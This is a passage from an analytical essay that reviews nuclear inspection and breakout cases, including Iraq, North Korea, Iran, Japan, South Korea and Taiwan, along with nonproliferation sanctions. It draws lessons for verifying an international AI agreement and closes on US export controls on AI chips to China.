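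That is plausible for Tuwaitha, because inspectors were already on the site. Tarmiya was harder, because someone first had to suspect it. According to the Washington Institute, air and soil sampling can detect a small enrichment plant from at most 30 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometers, so a country of Iraq's size (about 438,000 square kilometers) would need at least 155 sampling stations, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap.

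States do not have to sign the protocol, and Iran at first refused. A state that has signed may still protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, and if it shuts them out altogether, the IAEA can only report it to the Security Council. The protocol also does not give inspectors the unrestricted access to people and documents that they had in Iraq, which accepted those terms only after losing a war. Designers of an AI agreement should assume that inspectors will have powers closer to the protocol's, at least in any country strong enough to refuse more.

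### The false alarm of 2003

By October 1997 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material in useful amounts. It warned that finding no sign of forbidden work did not prove there was none. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* repeats the agency's advice to assume Iraq had kept documents and perhaps some components. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

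In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed equipment and documents instead of handing them over, and inspectors later had to dig in the desert to work out what had existed. The secrecy made it very hard for Iraq to show that it had destroyed everything. For the same reason, an AI developer ordered to delete a forbidden model should do so in front of inspectors.

An invented example shows how a record of lying can mislead. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that Iraq has restarted its program, and thinks that a guilty Iraq would be evasive 90% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time. Seeing evasion, the analyst should raise the estimate to

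0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

But if this government is evasive 80% of the time even when it has nothing to hide, the same calculation gives about 33%, so we learn almost nothing from its evasions. Many analysts seem to have mistaken Iraq's habitual evasiveness for evidence of guilt.

In a September 2002 dossier, reproduced in Scoop's *Iraq's Weapons Of Mass Destruction*, the British government asserted that Saddam had continued his weapons programs since the inspectors left. The dossier was part of the public case for confronting Iraq. Inspectors returned that November. On March 7, 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and needed more time to be sure.

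Baute complains that many policymakers trusted alarming television reports over dull technical ones. He was defending his own agency, but the American-led search after the invasion also found no revived program. The failure of the 1980s had damaged the agency's reputation, and people who remembered that failure gave too little weight to how much more inspectors could see in 2003. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people.

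## North Korea and Iran: from permitted nuclear work to breakout

Iraq ran out of time before it could turn its inspected reactor fuel into a bomb. North Korea, which had more time, expelled the inspectors watching its plutonium, left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran built enrichment plants in secret and kept running them under inspection after others found them. For years it was weeks away from having enough material for a bomb, though nobody has shown that it built one.

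Both countries could argue that most of their equipment was legal, because governments have usually read the NPT as allowing members to enrich uranium and extract plutonium under inspection (Bunn and Rhinelander, *NPT Withdrawal*).

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union, under American pressure, had made membership a condition of selling it four power reactors. North Korea was also finishing its own small reactor at Yongbyon. The design copied a British one that was already public, the uranium probably came from North Korean mines, and the Soviet Union had helped train the scientists. North Korea soon began building a plant nearby to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

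New members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are supposed to conclude a safeguards agreement within 18 months of starting negotiations. North Korea's agreement took effect more than six years after it joined, and until then the reactor ran without inspectors. In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium that it said came from a single round of extraction in 1990.

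Inspectors then took samples at the extraction plant. Separated plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so the ratio of the two shows roughly how long ago somebody extracted the plutonium. The samples pointed to three rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991. According to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026), IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms, which would be enough for at least one bomb.

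The samples were better evidence of when North Korea had extracted plutonium than of how much. In 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out that about 8.5 kilograms was the worst case in the American intelligence estimate, and that the true amount may have been only a few grams. Inspecting waste at two other sites could probably have settled the question, but North Korea refused to let the inspectors in. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

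North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after the United States agreed to talks. In the spring of 1994, it removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium earlier fuel had produced. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to North Korea and came back with an offer to negotiate.

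Peh and Park count the episode as a success for inspection, and they are right about 1992. Inspectors caught a false declaration within months of their first visit, whereas in Iraq they had missed a weapons program for a decade. But the Security Council could only call on North Korea to comply, because China would not support anything stronger.

### The freeze and the program beneath it

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor and extraction plant, stop building two much larger reactors, and stay in the NPT. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors that were harder to misuse and send 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the reactors were finished.

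IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but they could not investigate elsewhere. North Korea did not have to open its other sites until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The IAEA thought it would then need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, but it never got to do so.

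North Korea largely kept its promises on plutonium. About 8,000 used fuel rods, holding 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium, went into sealed containers under IAEA monitoring. In 1998 a press leak revealed that American military intelligence suspected a secret reactor in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated a visit, and its inspectors found that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor.

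North Korea's secret program was uranium enrichment. It got centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the network of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, apparently in exchange for missiles. The Clinton administration knew something of this, but in 2002 new intelligence on North Korea's purchases suggested that the program was much more advanced. That October, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to the program, which it then denied.

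The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea announced the end of the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On January 10, 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day.

Lewis thinks the United States should have responded by keeping the plutonium freeze and negotiating separately about enrichment, as the Clinton administration had tried to do about missiles. Instead it suspended its side of the agreement, which freed North Korea to use a reactor and fuel that were ready. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

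Opponents of the deal argued that North Korea was receiving oil and having reactors built for it while it developed a second route to the bomb. That was a good reason to demand more inspections, but a poor one to give up the inspections already in place at Yongbyon. A regulator who caught an AI licensee running a small secret project would face a similar choice. Revoking the license would punish the cheating, but if the licensee kept its chips, revocation could also end the monitoring of its largest data centers.

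### Whether North Korea lawfully left

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

In 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice that it was withdrawing from the NPT. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months in 1993, before it suspended its first withdrawal. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most observers thought the notice period had to start again, which would have made the withdrawal effective on April 10, 2003. On that view, the dispute over notice no longer mattered after that date, but there was still the objection that a state already violating the treaty should not be able to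 leave it. Germany proposed such a rule in 2004, and the IAEA had found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement in 1993.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was never absolute. The drafters took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 test ban treaty, then added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. When Brazil complained that these additions limited the right to withdraw, the Soviet delegate agreed but defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, set conditions on it or forbid it if it sees a threat to peace.

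That is a plausible reading, but the Council has never acted on it. China and Russia blocked even a critical statement in April 2003, and the Council expressed only "concern". The treaty's members also have not agreed on whether North Korea left. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, says that North Korea's name plate stayed behind the chair's desk at treaty conferences, because either displaying it or throwing it away would have implied an answer. New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure* reports that North Korea's UN envoy repeated in 2026 that the treaty does not bind the country.

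France and Germany also proposed that states leaving the treaty should return what they had received as members, or keep it under safeguards. This would have had little effect on North Korea, since it had built the Yongbyon reactor itself. An exit clause for AI would have the same problem with chips a state had made itself, and with skills, which nobody can return.

### Four years from restart to test

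North Korea restarted its plutonium program in December 2002 and tested a bomb on October 9, 2006. When the American physicist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, the pond that had held the used fuel rods was empty, so North Korea had probably extracted enough plutonium for several bombs in about a year. It needed nearly three more years to test one. The explosion was under a kiloton, far weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, so the device probably did not work as planned.

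This breakout was slow. Other countries noticed within days and had almost four years to act. But North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and China kept the Security Council from acting. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear program only after the test. The breakout succeeded because the major powers never agreed on a response, which made response time, in the first section's terms, longer than breakout time.

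### Delay, cover or both

The freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium program. If the small reactor had run for the eight years of the freeze, it would have made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms in all. With the 20 to 28 kilograms in the used fuel rods, that would have been enough for roughly ten to fifteen bombs at 5 to 7 kilograms each.

The Arms Control Association cites a much higher estimate by Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, who thought that North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the deal. His estimate assumes that North Korea would have finished the two larger reactors, which American intelligence expected to make about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, so the country might well not have finished them on time anyway. But it still never finished them after the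 freeze ended, which was a lasting benefit of the deal.

The deal also gave North Korea some cover for secret work, because inspectors had to stay at the frozen sites and the two governments had agreed to leave the question of undeclared work for later. The secret route eventually became the more important one. In 2021, Hecker estimated North Korea's stock at 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and, very roughly, 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Hecker and Serbin, *North Korea Hinge Points*). He thought the country had enough material for four to six bombs in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020.

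Those figures weaken the claim that keeping the Agreed Framework would have kept North Korea from the bomb. A plutonium freeze could not have stopped the centrifuges. But North Korea got its centrifuges from smugglers, not from the consortium building its reactors, and could have done so without any deal. Permitting the reactor work therefore helped secure a large delay while giving North Korea modest cover for secret work, which would have been smaller if inspectors had kept the right to inspect other sites.

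### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors had not found the plant, but they confirmed it once they knew where to look. Iran had also obtained centrifuge designs from Khan's network.

Building the plant was not clearly illegal, because the safeguards rules that then applied to Iran required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors soon found that Iran had secretly imported uranium and experimented with it, which broke its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board found Iran in violation in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the disclosure.

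Iran had also worked on designing a weapon. American intelligence later concluded that Iran stopped the organized part of this work in 2003. After that, Iran mostly looked like a hedging state. It continued enriching uranium, with breaks, in plants that inspectors visited.

In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it knew the plant had been discovered. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

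### What the 2015 deal changed

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials estimated that it needed two to three months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In July 2015 it reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and much closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions.

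The deal allowed Iran 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz and no enrichment at Fordow. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% uranium-235, the level of ordinary power-station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Weapons generally use about 90%. Iran shipped almost all its enriched uranium to Russia. The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised breakout time to about a year.

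A simple formula shows why limits on both centrifuges and stock mattered:

T = (N − D) / R

T is the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, N is the total enrichment work required, D is the work already done on the uranium in stock, and R is the work the centrifuges can do each month. I invented the numbers in the next table to reproduce the official estimates, and did not try to model real centrifuges.

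| Situation | N | D | R | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 months |
| Fewer centrifuges only | 12 | 4.5 | 1 | 7.5 months |
| Smaller stock only | 12 | 0 | 3 | 4 months |
| Both limits, as in the deal | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| Old number of centrifuges, stock enriched to 60% | 12 | 11 | 3 | about 10 days |

Neither limit alone would have produced a one-year breakout time. The last row shows what happens when a country keeps, with or without permission, material that is most of the way to weapon grade. For a licensed AI developer, R corresponds to its chips and D to the progress already built into its lawful models. Limiting its chips would therefore do little if its best lawful model were already close to a forbidden one.

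The official estimates cover only the time needed to make the material for a first bomb. They assume that Iran would run its known plants at full speed and have no serious accidents. Making a weapon takes longer. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress that Iran could make the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon. North Korea's experience suggests that a reliable weapon could take longer still. But the rest of the work is much easier to hide once the material leaves a known plant, so the time needed to make the material is the better guide to how long other countries have to act.

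### From the American exit to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the deal's main limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2019 it built up a larger stock of enriched uranium and resumed enrichment at Fordow. In early 2021 it began enriching to 20% and reduced inspectors' access, and that April it began enriching to 60%, a level with little civilian use. By 2022 American officials were describing its breakout time in weeks. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks.

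Iran did most of this in view of the remaining inspectors and used it to press for sanctions relief. It stayed in the NPT and, as far as American intelligence could tell, did not decide to build a bomb. As late as March 2025, the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building one.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in violation of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack on June 22, and the fighting stopped two days later.

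The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). They also left the IAEA unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency last estimated the most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing began. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

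A larger war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran while it was negotiating with Washington over its nuclear program. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the fighting again damaged nuclear sites. Ceasefires in April and June broke down, and the conflict had not ended by early December.

Inspectors still have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency told its members on November 13 that it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says routine inspections are impossible while it is under attack, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine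 nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle. The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward access.

| Period | Official estimate of time to material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | two to three months |
| Under the deal | about a year |
| 2022 to 2024 | a few weeks, later one or two |
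| Late 2026 | no reliable public estimate |

How long Iran would now need to build a bomb depends on whether it can recover its uranium and whether it has secret working centrifuges. It may need years if neither is true, but could need much less time if both are, and no inspectors are in position to give warning. The attacks probably reduced what Iran can do at its known plants, but they made the worst case harder to rule out.

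### Permitted enrichment or the broken deal

Critics of the 2015 deal fault the decision to let Iran enrich uranium at all. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would leave Iran with a vast nuclear infrastructure and that its main limits would expire in about a decade. A month later, President Obama conceded part of this, saying that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Enrichment also taught Iranian engineers skills that no later agreement could remove.

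Supporters of the Iran deal blame its collapse for Iran's later nuclear advances. Breakout time was about a year while the deal's limits held, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% almost three years after the United States left the deal. North Korea reopened its plutonium plant only after the Agreed Framework broke down. In both cases, ending a deal because it was too weak also ended the limits it had imposed.

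The critics are right about where the capability came from, but a ban on enrichment was hard to obtain. For years the United States insisted that Iran have no enrichment, and in that time Iran went from fewer than 200 centrifuges in a test plant to about 19,000. The supporters better explain the crisis after 2018, since the deal's limits were still years from expiring. Their case is weaker for the 2030s, when Iran could have reached a very short breakout time without breaking any limit unless a new agreement had replaced the old one.

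A stronger agreement would probably have set lower limits on enrichment and kept them in place longer, or put enrichment under international ownership, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946. It would also have needed to survive a change of government in Washington, since the United States left the deal before Iran exceeded its enrichment limits. Designers of AI licenses usually worry more about licensees breaking the terms than about other parties withdrawing.

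### Why one tested and the other waited

In technical terms, Iran was closer to producing bomb material in 2024 than North Korea had been at most points before its first nuclear test. But the two countries differed more in what their opponents could do. North Korea could threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery and count on China's support at the Security Council. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran and were willing to accept the consequences, so if Iran rushed to build a bomb, it risked being attacked before it finished.

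Stopping short of a weapon did not protect Iran either. It won sanctions relief in 2015 but was bombed ten years later, while North Korea built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked. Other governments may conclude that being close to a weapon without having one is the most dangerous position. The comparison overstates how much a bomb protects a country, because North Korea was already hard to attack before it had one, but leaders may not take that into account.

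If the United States or China broke out of an AI agreement, its position would be closer to North Korea's than to Iran's, because nobody could safely bomb its data centers. The other parties would need a way to respond without force, such as chips that need regular permission to run, and they would need it in place before the breakout began.

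## States that could have built the bomb and did not

Most countries able to build a bomb never did. People remember the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Iran because each government hid something and was found out. These cases are a poor sample, and drawing lessons only from them makes cheating look more common than it is.

### Counting the programs

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later gave up its bombs, so nine have them now. The number that launched a program is uncertain because governments rarely announce when research becomes a weapons program. Another posting of Bleek's summary gives 16, and Narang counts 19.

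Any such list leaves out programs that nobody discovered, so it makes detection look better than it is. Until March 1993, outsiders could only guess that South Africa had built bombs, and they might never learn of a small laboratory effort that a government quietly closed.

The list also leaves out countries that had the means to build a bomb but never looked into it. Ten of the 17 programs succeeded, or 59%, but those ten are only 32% of the 31 countries that explored a bomb. The share would be lower still if the count included every country with enough industry to try. Leaving these countries out also distorts the picture of why countries seek a bomb. A study of only the 17 would show that many had hostile neighbors, but not how many other countries had hostile neighbors and never looked into a bomb.

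### Japan

Japan is the closest nuclear equivalent to a licensed insider. It enriches uranium and has plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing), and other governments accept this. At the end of 2025 it owned 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, which had extracted it from Japanese reactor fuel under contract.

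The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so Japan's domestic stock alone would be enough for more than 1,200. Japan already has the material, so T in the formula for Iran's breakout time is zero for Japan, though it would still have to design and build a weapon. Japan has had a short breakout time for decades and has not built a bomb, so a short breakout time is not enough to make a country break out.

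Inspectors watch Japan closely. The IAEA has a regional office in Tokyo and shares a laboratory with Japanese inspectors at the large reprocessing plant in Rokkasho. Japan also accepts the Additional Protocol. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had found no sign of diverted material or undeclared nuclear work in Japan in 2025.

The Cabinet Office publishes the accounts in kilograms. In 2025 the reprocessing plants held 3.2 kilograms less than their books showed, and the fuel fabrication plant held half a kilogram more. Such gaps can come from measurement errors or from powder that sticks to equipment. The shortfall was less than 0.1% of what the reprocessing plants held, and less than half the amount needed for a bomb.

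But those plants extracted no plutonium that year. Rokkasho could extract about 8 tons a year at full capacity, and a 1% measurement error would then be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors would have to rely on cameras, seals and their own presence more than on measurements of the plutonium. AI chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units that an inspector can count, but finding out what they are computing is harder.

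The American alliance is probably the main reason Japan has not built a bomb. Around 1970, President Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defense and began to mend relations with China. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) reports that Japanese officials then reconsidered a bomb, and that American reassurance helped persuade them to settle for the ability to build one. Miller expects that building a bomb now would bring Chinese sanctions, nuclear trade sanctions that would hurt Japan's power stations, and possibly the end of the alliance.

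Opposition at home also matters. Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, its law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. This fits Sagan's norms model, but public opposition may be less firm than it looks. Dang (2026) reports in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* that an American survey found support for a bomb could rise quickly in Japan or South Korea if the other acquired one.

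Inspections, the alliance with the United States and public opinion have all discouraged Japan from building a bomb for half a century. Because none of them has gone away in that time, it is hard to tell how much of Japan's restraint each one explains.

Japan still attracts suspicion, mainly because it has so little use for the plutonium. In July 2018 it adopted a policy of reducing its stock. The Japan Times (2019) reported a total of 45.7 tons at the end of that year, so the stock has fallen by only 1.3 tons in seven years. Further cuts depend on the unfinished plants at Rokkasho, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025), and one of those plants would extract more plutonium. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other countries without nuclear weapons that report under the same guidelines, have almost none. An AI licensee that owned far more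 chips than its customers needed would attract similar suspicion, even if it passed every inspection.

### South Korea

South Korea and Taiwan did start secret programs, and both depended on the United States when they did.

According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020), President Park Chung-hee turned to nuclear weapons because Nixon planned to withdraw American troops from South Korea. Park set up research institutes and tried to buy a French reprocessing plant. A secret American report said that Park had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977 (National Security Archive, 2017). In June 1975 Park told an American newspaper that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if American nuclear protection ended.

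South Korea denied any military purpose, but American officials did not believe it. In one memo published by the National Security Archive, they argued that the French plant would supply weapons-grade plutonium if South Korea ever dropped its safeguards. They also saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's position and recommended more pressure. American diplomats pressed Park directly and got Canada and France to help. The United States backed these efforts by threatening a weaker security relationship.

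It worked gradually. Park broke off the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended the weapons program that December, according to a CIA report described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The institutes that worked on weapons and missiles stayed open until Park's successor closed them in 1982.

Reassuring South Korea was the harder part. In 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from the country, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defense treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But the troops who made the American promise believable were about to leave. Carter shelved the withdrawal in 1979.

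The question of whether South Korea should build the bomb has come back. In 2023 the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear deterrence and visits by nuclear-armed submarines, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. *South Korea to enshrine nuclear non-proliferation pledge in law* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government was preparing to put that pledge into law as part of a plan for nuclear-powered submarines. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), a Korea Times editorial from the same week, complained that the United States was willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium while it restricted South Korea. An AI licensing body should expect similar complaints about double standards after every license it grants.

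### Taiwan

Taiwan depended even more on the United States than South Korea did, and it kept trying for longer. In 1972 the CIA concluded that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to make and test a bomb. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The CIA doubted that Taiwan would test or stockpile weapons, because it could lose American support if it did.

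The declassified papers in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, show what followed.

| Year | What American officials found | What Taiwan agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A secret effort to get reprocessing technology | To stop all reprocessing work |
| 1977 | Renewed contacts with a Dutch firm, and an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond | To close a laboratory, suspend the reactor and redirect research |
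| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military institute | Never to develop nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A new facility for separating plutonium | To dismantle it and shut the reactor for good |

American officials warned that Taiwan could lose nuclear cooperation, which its power stations needed. They also demanded its plutonium and sent in their own inspection teams. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained of treatment "which few other countries would tolerate". In return, Taiwan kept its civil nuclear program and could restart the reactor under stricter conditions.

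This cooperation also let the United States monitor Taiwan's nuclear scientists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. But American officials learned much of what they knew about the last attempt from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant. The agency took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988.

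Because Taiwan depended on the United States, it backed down each time the Americans confronted it with evidence, but this didn't stop it from trying again. An AI agreement that relied on leverage would likewise need inspectors and informants who stayed in place after the first promise to stop.

### Libya and South Africa

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October, Western governments diverted a ship and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and in December Libya announced that it was giving up the program. It got relief from sanctions in return, though the program's value was uncertain because Libya had never got close to a bomb. In 2011 NATO intervened in an uprising against Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels then killed him. North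 Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their own weapons. Miller (2019) sensibly recommends that the United States make sanctions relief prompt and stop tying it to unrelated disputes, but this would not have saved Gaddafi.

South Africa built six bombs outside the NPT with uranium it enriched itself. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program soon after taking office in 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white rule was nearing its end. South Africa dismantled the bombs without inspectors present, just as Iraq destroyed equipment without them in 1991. But it later let inspectors go where they asked and gave them years of records from its enrichment plant, and the inspectors concluded that its account was sound. It had joined the NPT in July 1991, and it disclosed the program publicly in March 1993. Records would be less convincing for AI, because inspectors can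 compare a quantity of uranium with what a plant produced, whereas a developer that deletes a model may have kept a perfect copy.

### Whom sanctions deter

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and two case studies, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions had deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programs but had failed to stop programs already under way. The countries deterred were mostly those that relied on the United States for trade or protection, while more insulated regimes started programs anyway and were then sanctioned.

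Studying only the sanctions that were imposed can hide the success of threatening them. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of US sanctions deters all 15. The other five go ahead, and the United States sanctions them, which stops one. Anyone who studies only the imposed sanctions will see one success in five, although the policy kept 16 of the 20 governments from getting a bomb.

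Taiwan seems to contradict the finding, since pressure stopped a program that had already begun. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains this as a miscalculation, arguing that credible threats can stop a program in progress if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

A dependent country often also has American protection, so it may have less need of a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan help separate the two explanations. Both started or sped up their programs when American protection looked doubtful and backed down while it still did, which suggests the threats had an effect of their own.

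Miller's 2024 paper compares how hard the United States tried with its friends:

| Country | What the United States did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Put the alliance at stake, and offered a say in NATO's nuclear planning | No bomb |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Threatened the security relationship, and offered inducements | Programs ended |
| France | Offered inducements only | Bomb |
| Britain | Made little effort | Bomb |
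| Pakistan | Made threats it then undercut, and withheld a stronger security promise | Bomb |

The pattern is suggestive, but the United States may have pushed hardest where it expected to succeed. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF book review forum add that Miller neglects suppliers' controls on nuclear exports and the Soviet Union's part in preventing proliferation. The United States has also not had to carry out its threat of sanctions against a partner's government since 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

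### Leverage over the United States and China

Most countries would be in South Korea's position under an AI agreement. They depend on the United States or China for chips, cloud computing or protection, and the two powers together could impose heavy penalties for secret development. A licensed AI industry running on imported chips would add to this dependence, much as Miller found nuclear energy programs did. But the great powers might not use their leverage. In the 1980s the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and either power might overlook a useful ally's secret data center.

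Nobody has that kind of leverage over the United States or China. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, but the threat is hard to believe because Taiwan needs American weapons and the Netherlands needs NATO. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American industry needs, but withholding them would not shut down a data center that already has its chips.

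The United States has more technical leverage over China, but it has already used much of it through export controls on chips. In the inequality for covert programs, those controls add nothing to L, the loss if caught, because China is denied the chips whether it cheats or not. The United States could offer to lift some controls in exchange for compliance and restore them after a violation. China would then have something to lose, but it would also have more chips to break out with, and after watching Libya and Iran it might not trust the offer.

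The most believable threat either power could make is probably to resume its own AI development, since doing so would have few drawbacks beyond the danger of the AI itself. But the threat would do very little to deter a government that expects to finish before its rival can catch up.

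## Smuggled and licensed AI chips under US export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and has usually refused to grant one. These controls provide the only record of what companies do when a government forbids them something they need to build frontier AI. The US government has also twice switched from refusing sales of a chip to allowing them, which gives some evidence on whether legal sales reduce cheating.

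### From refusal to licensed sales

The basic US policy is to deny exports by default, with approved exceptions, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then offered China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with them. Chinese firms bought almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. In April 2025 the department began to require a license for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

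The next chip at issue was the H200. It is much stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications one by one. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

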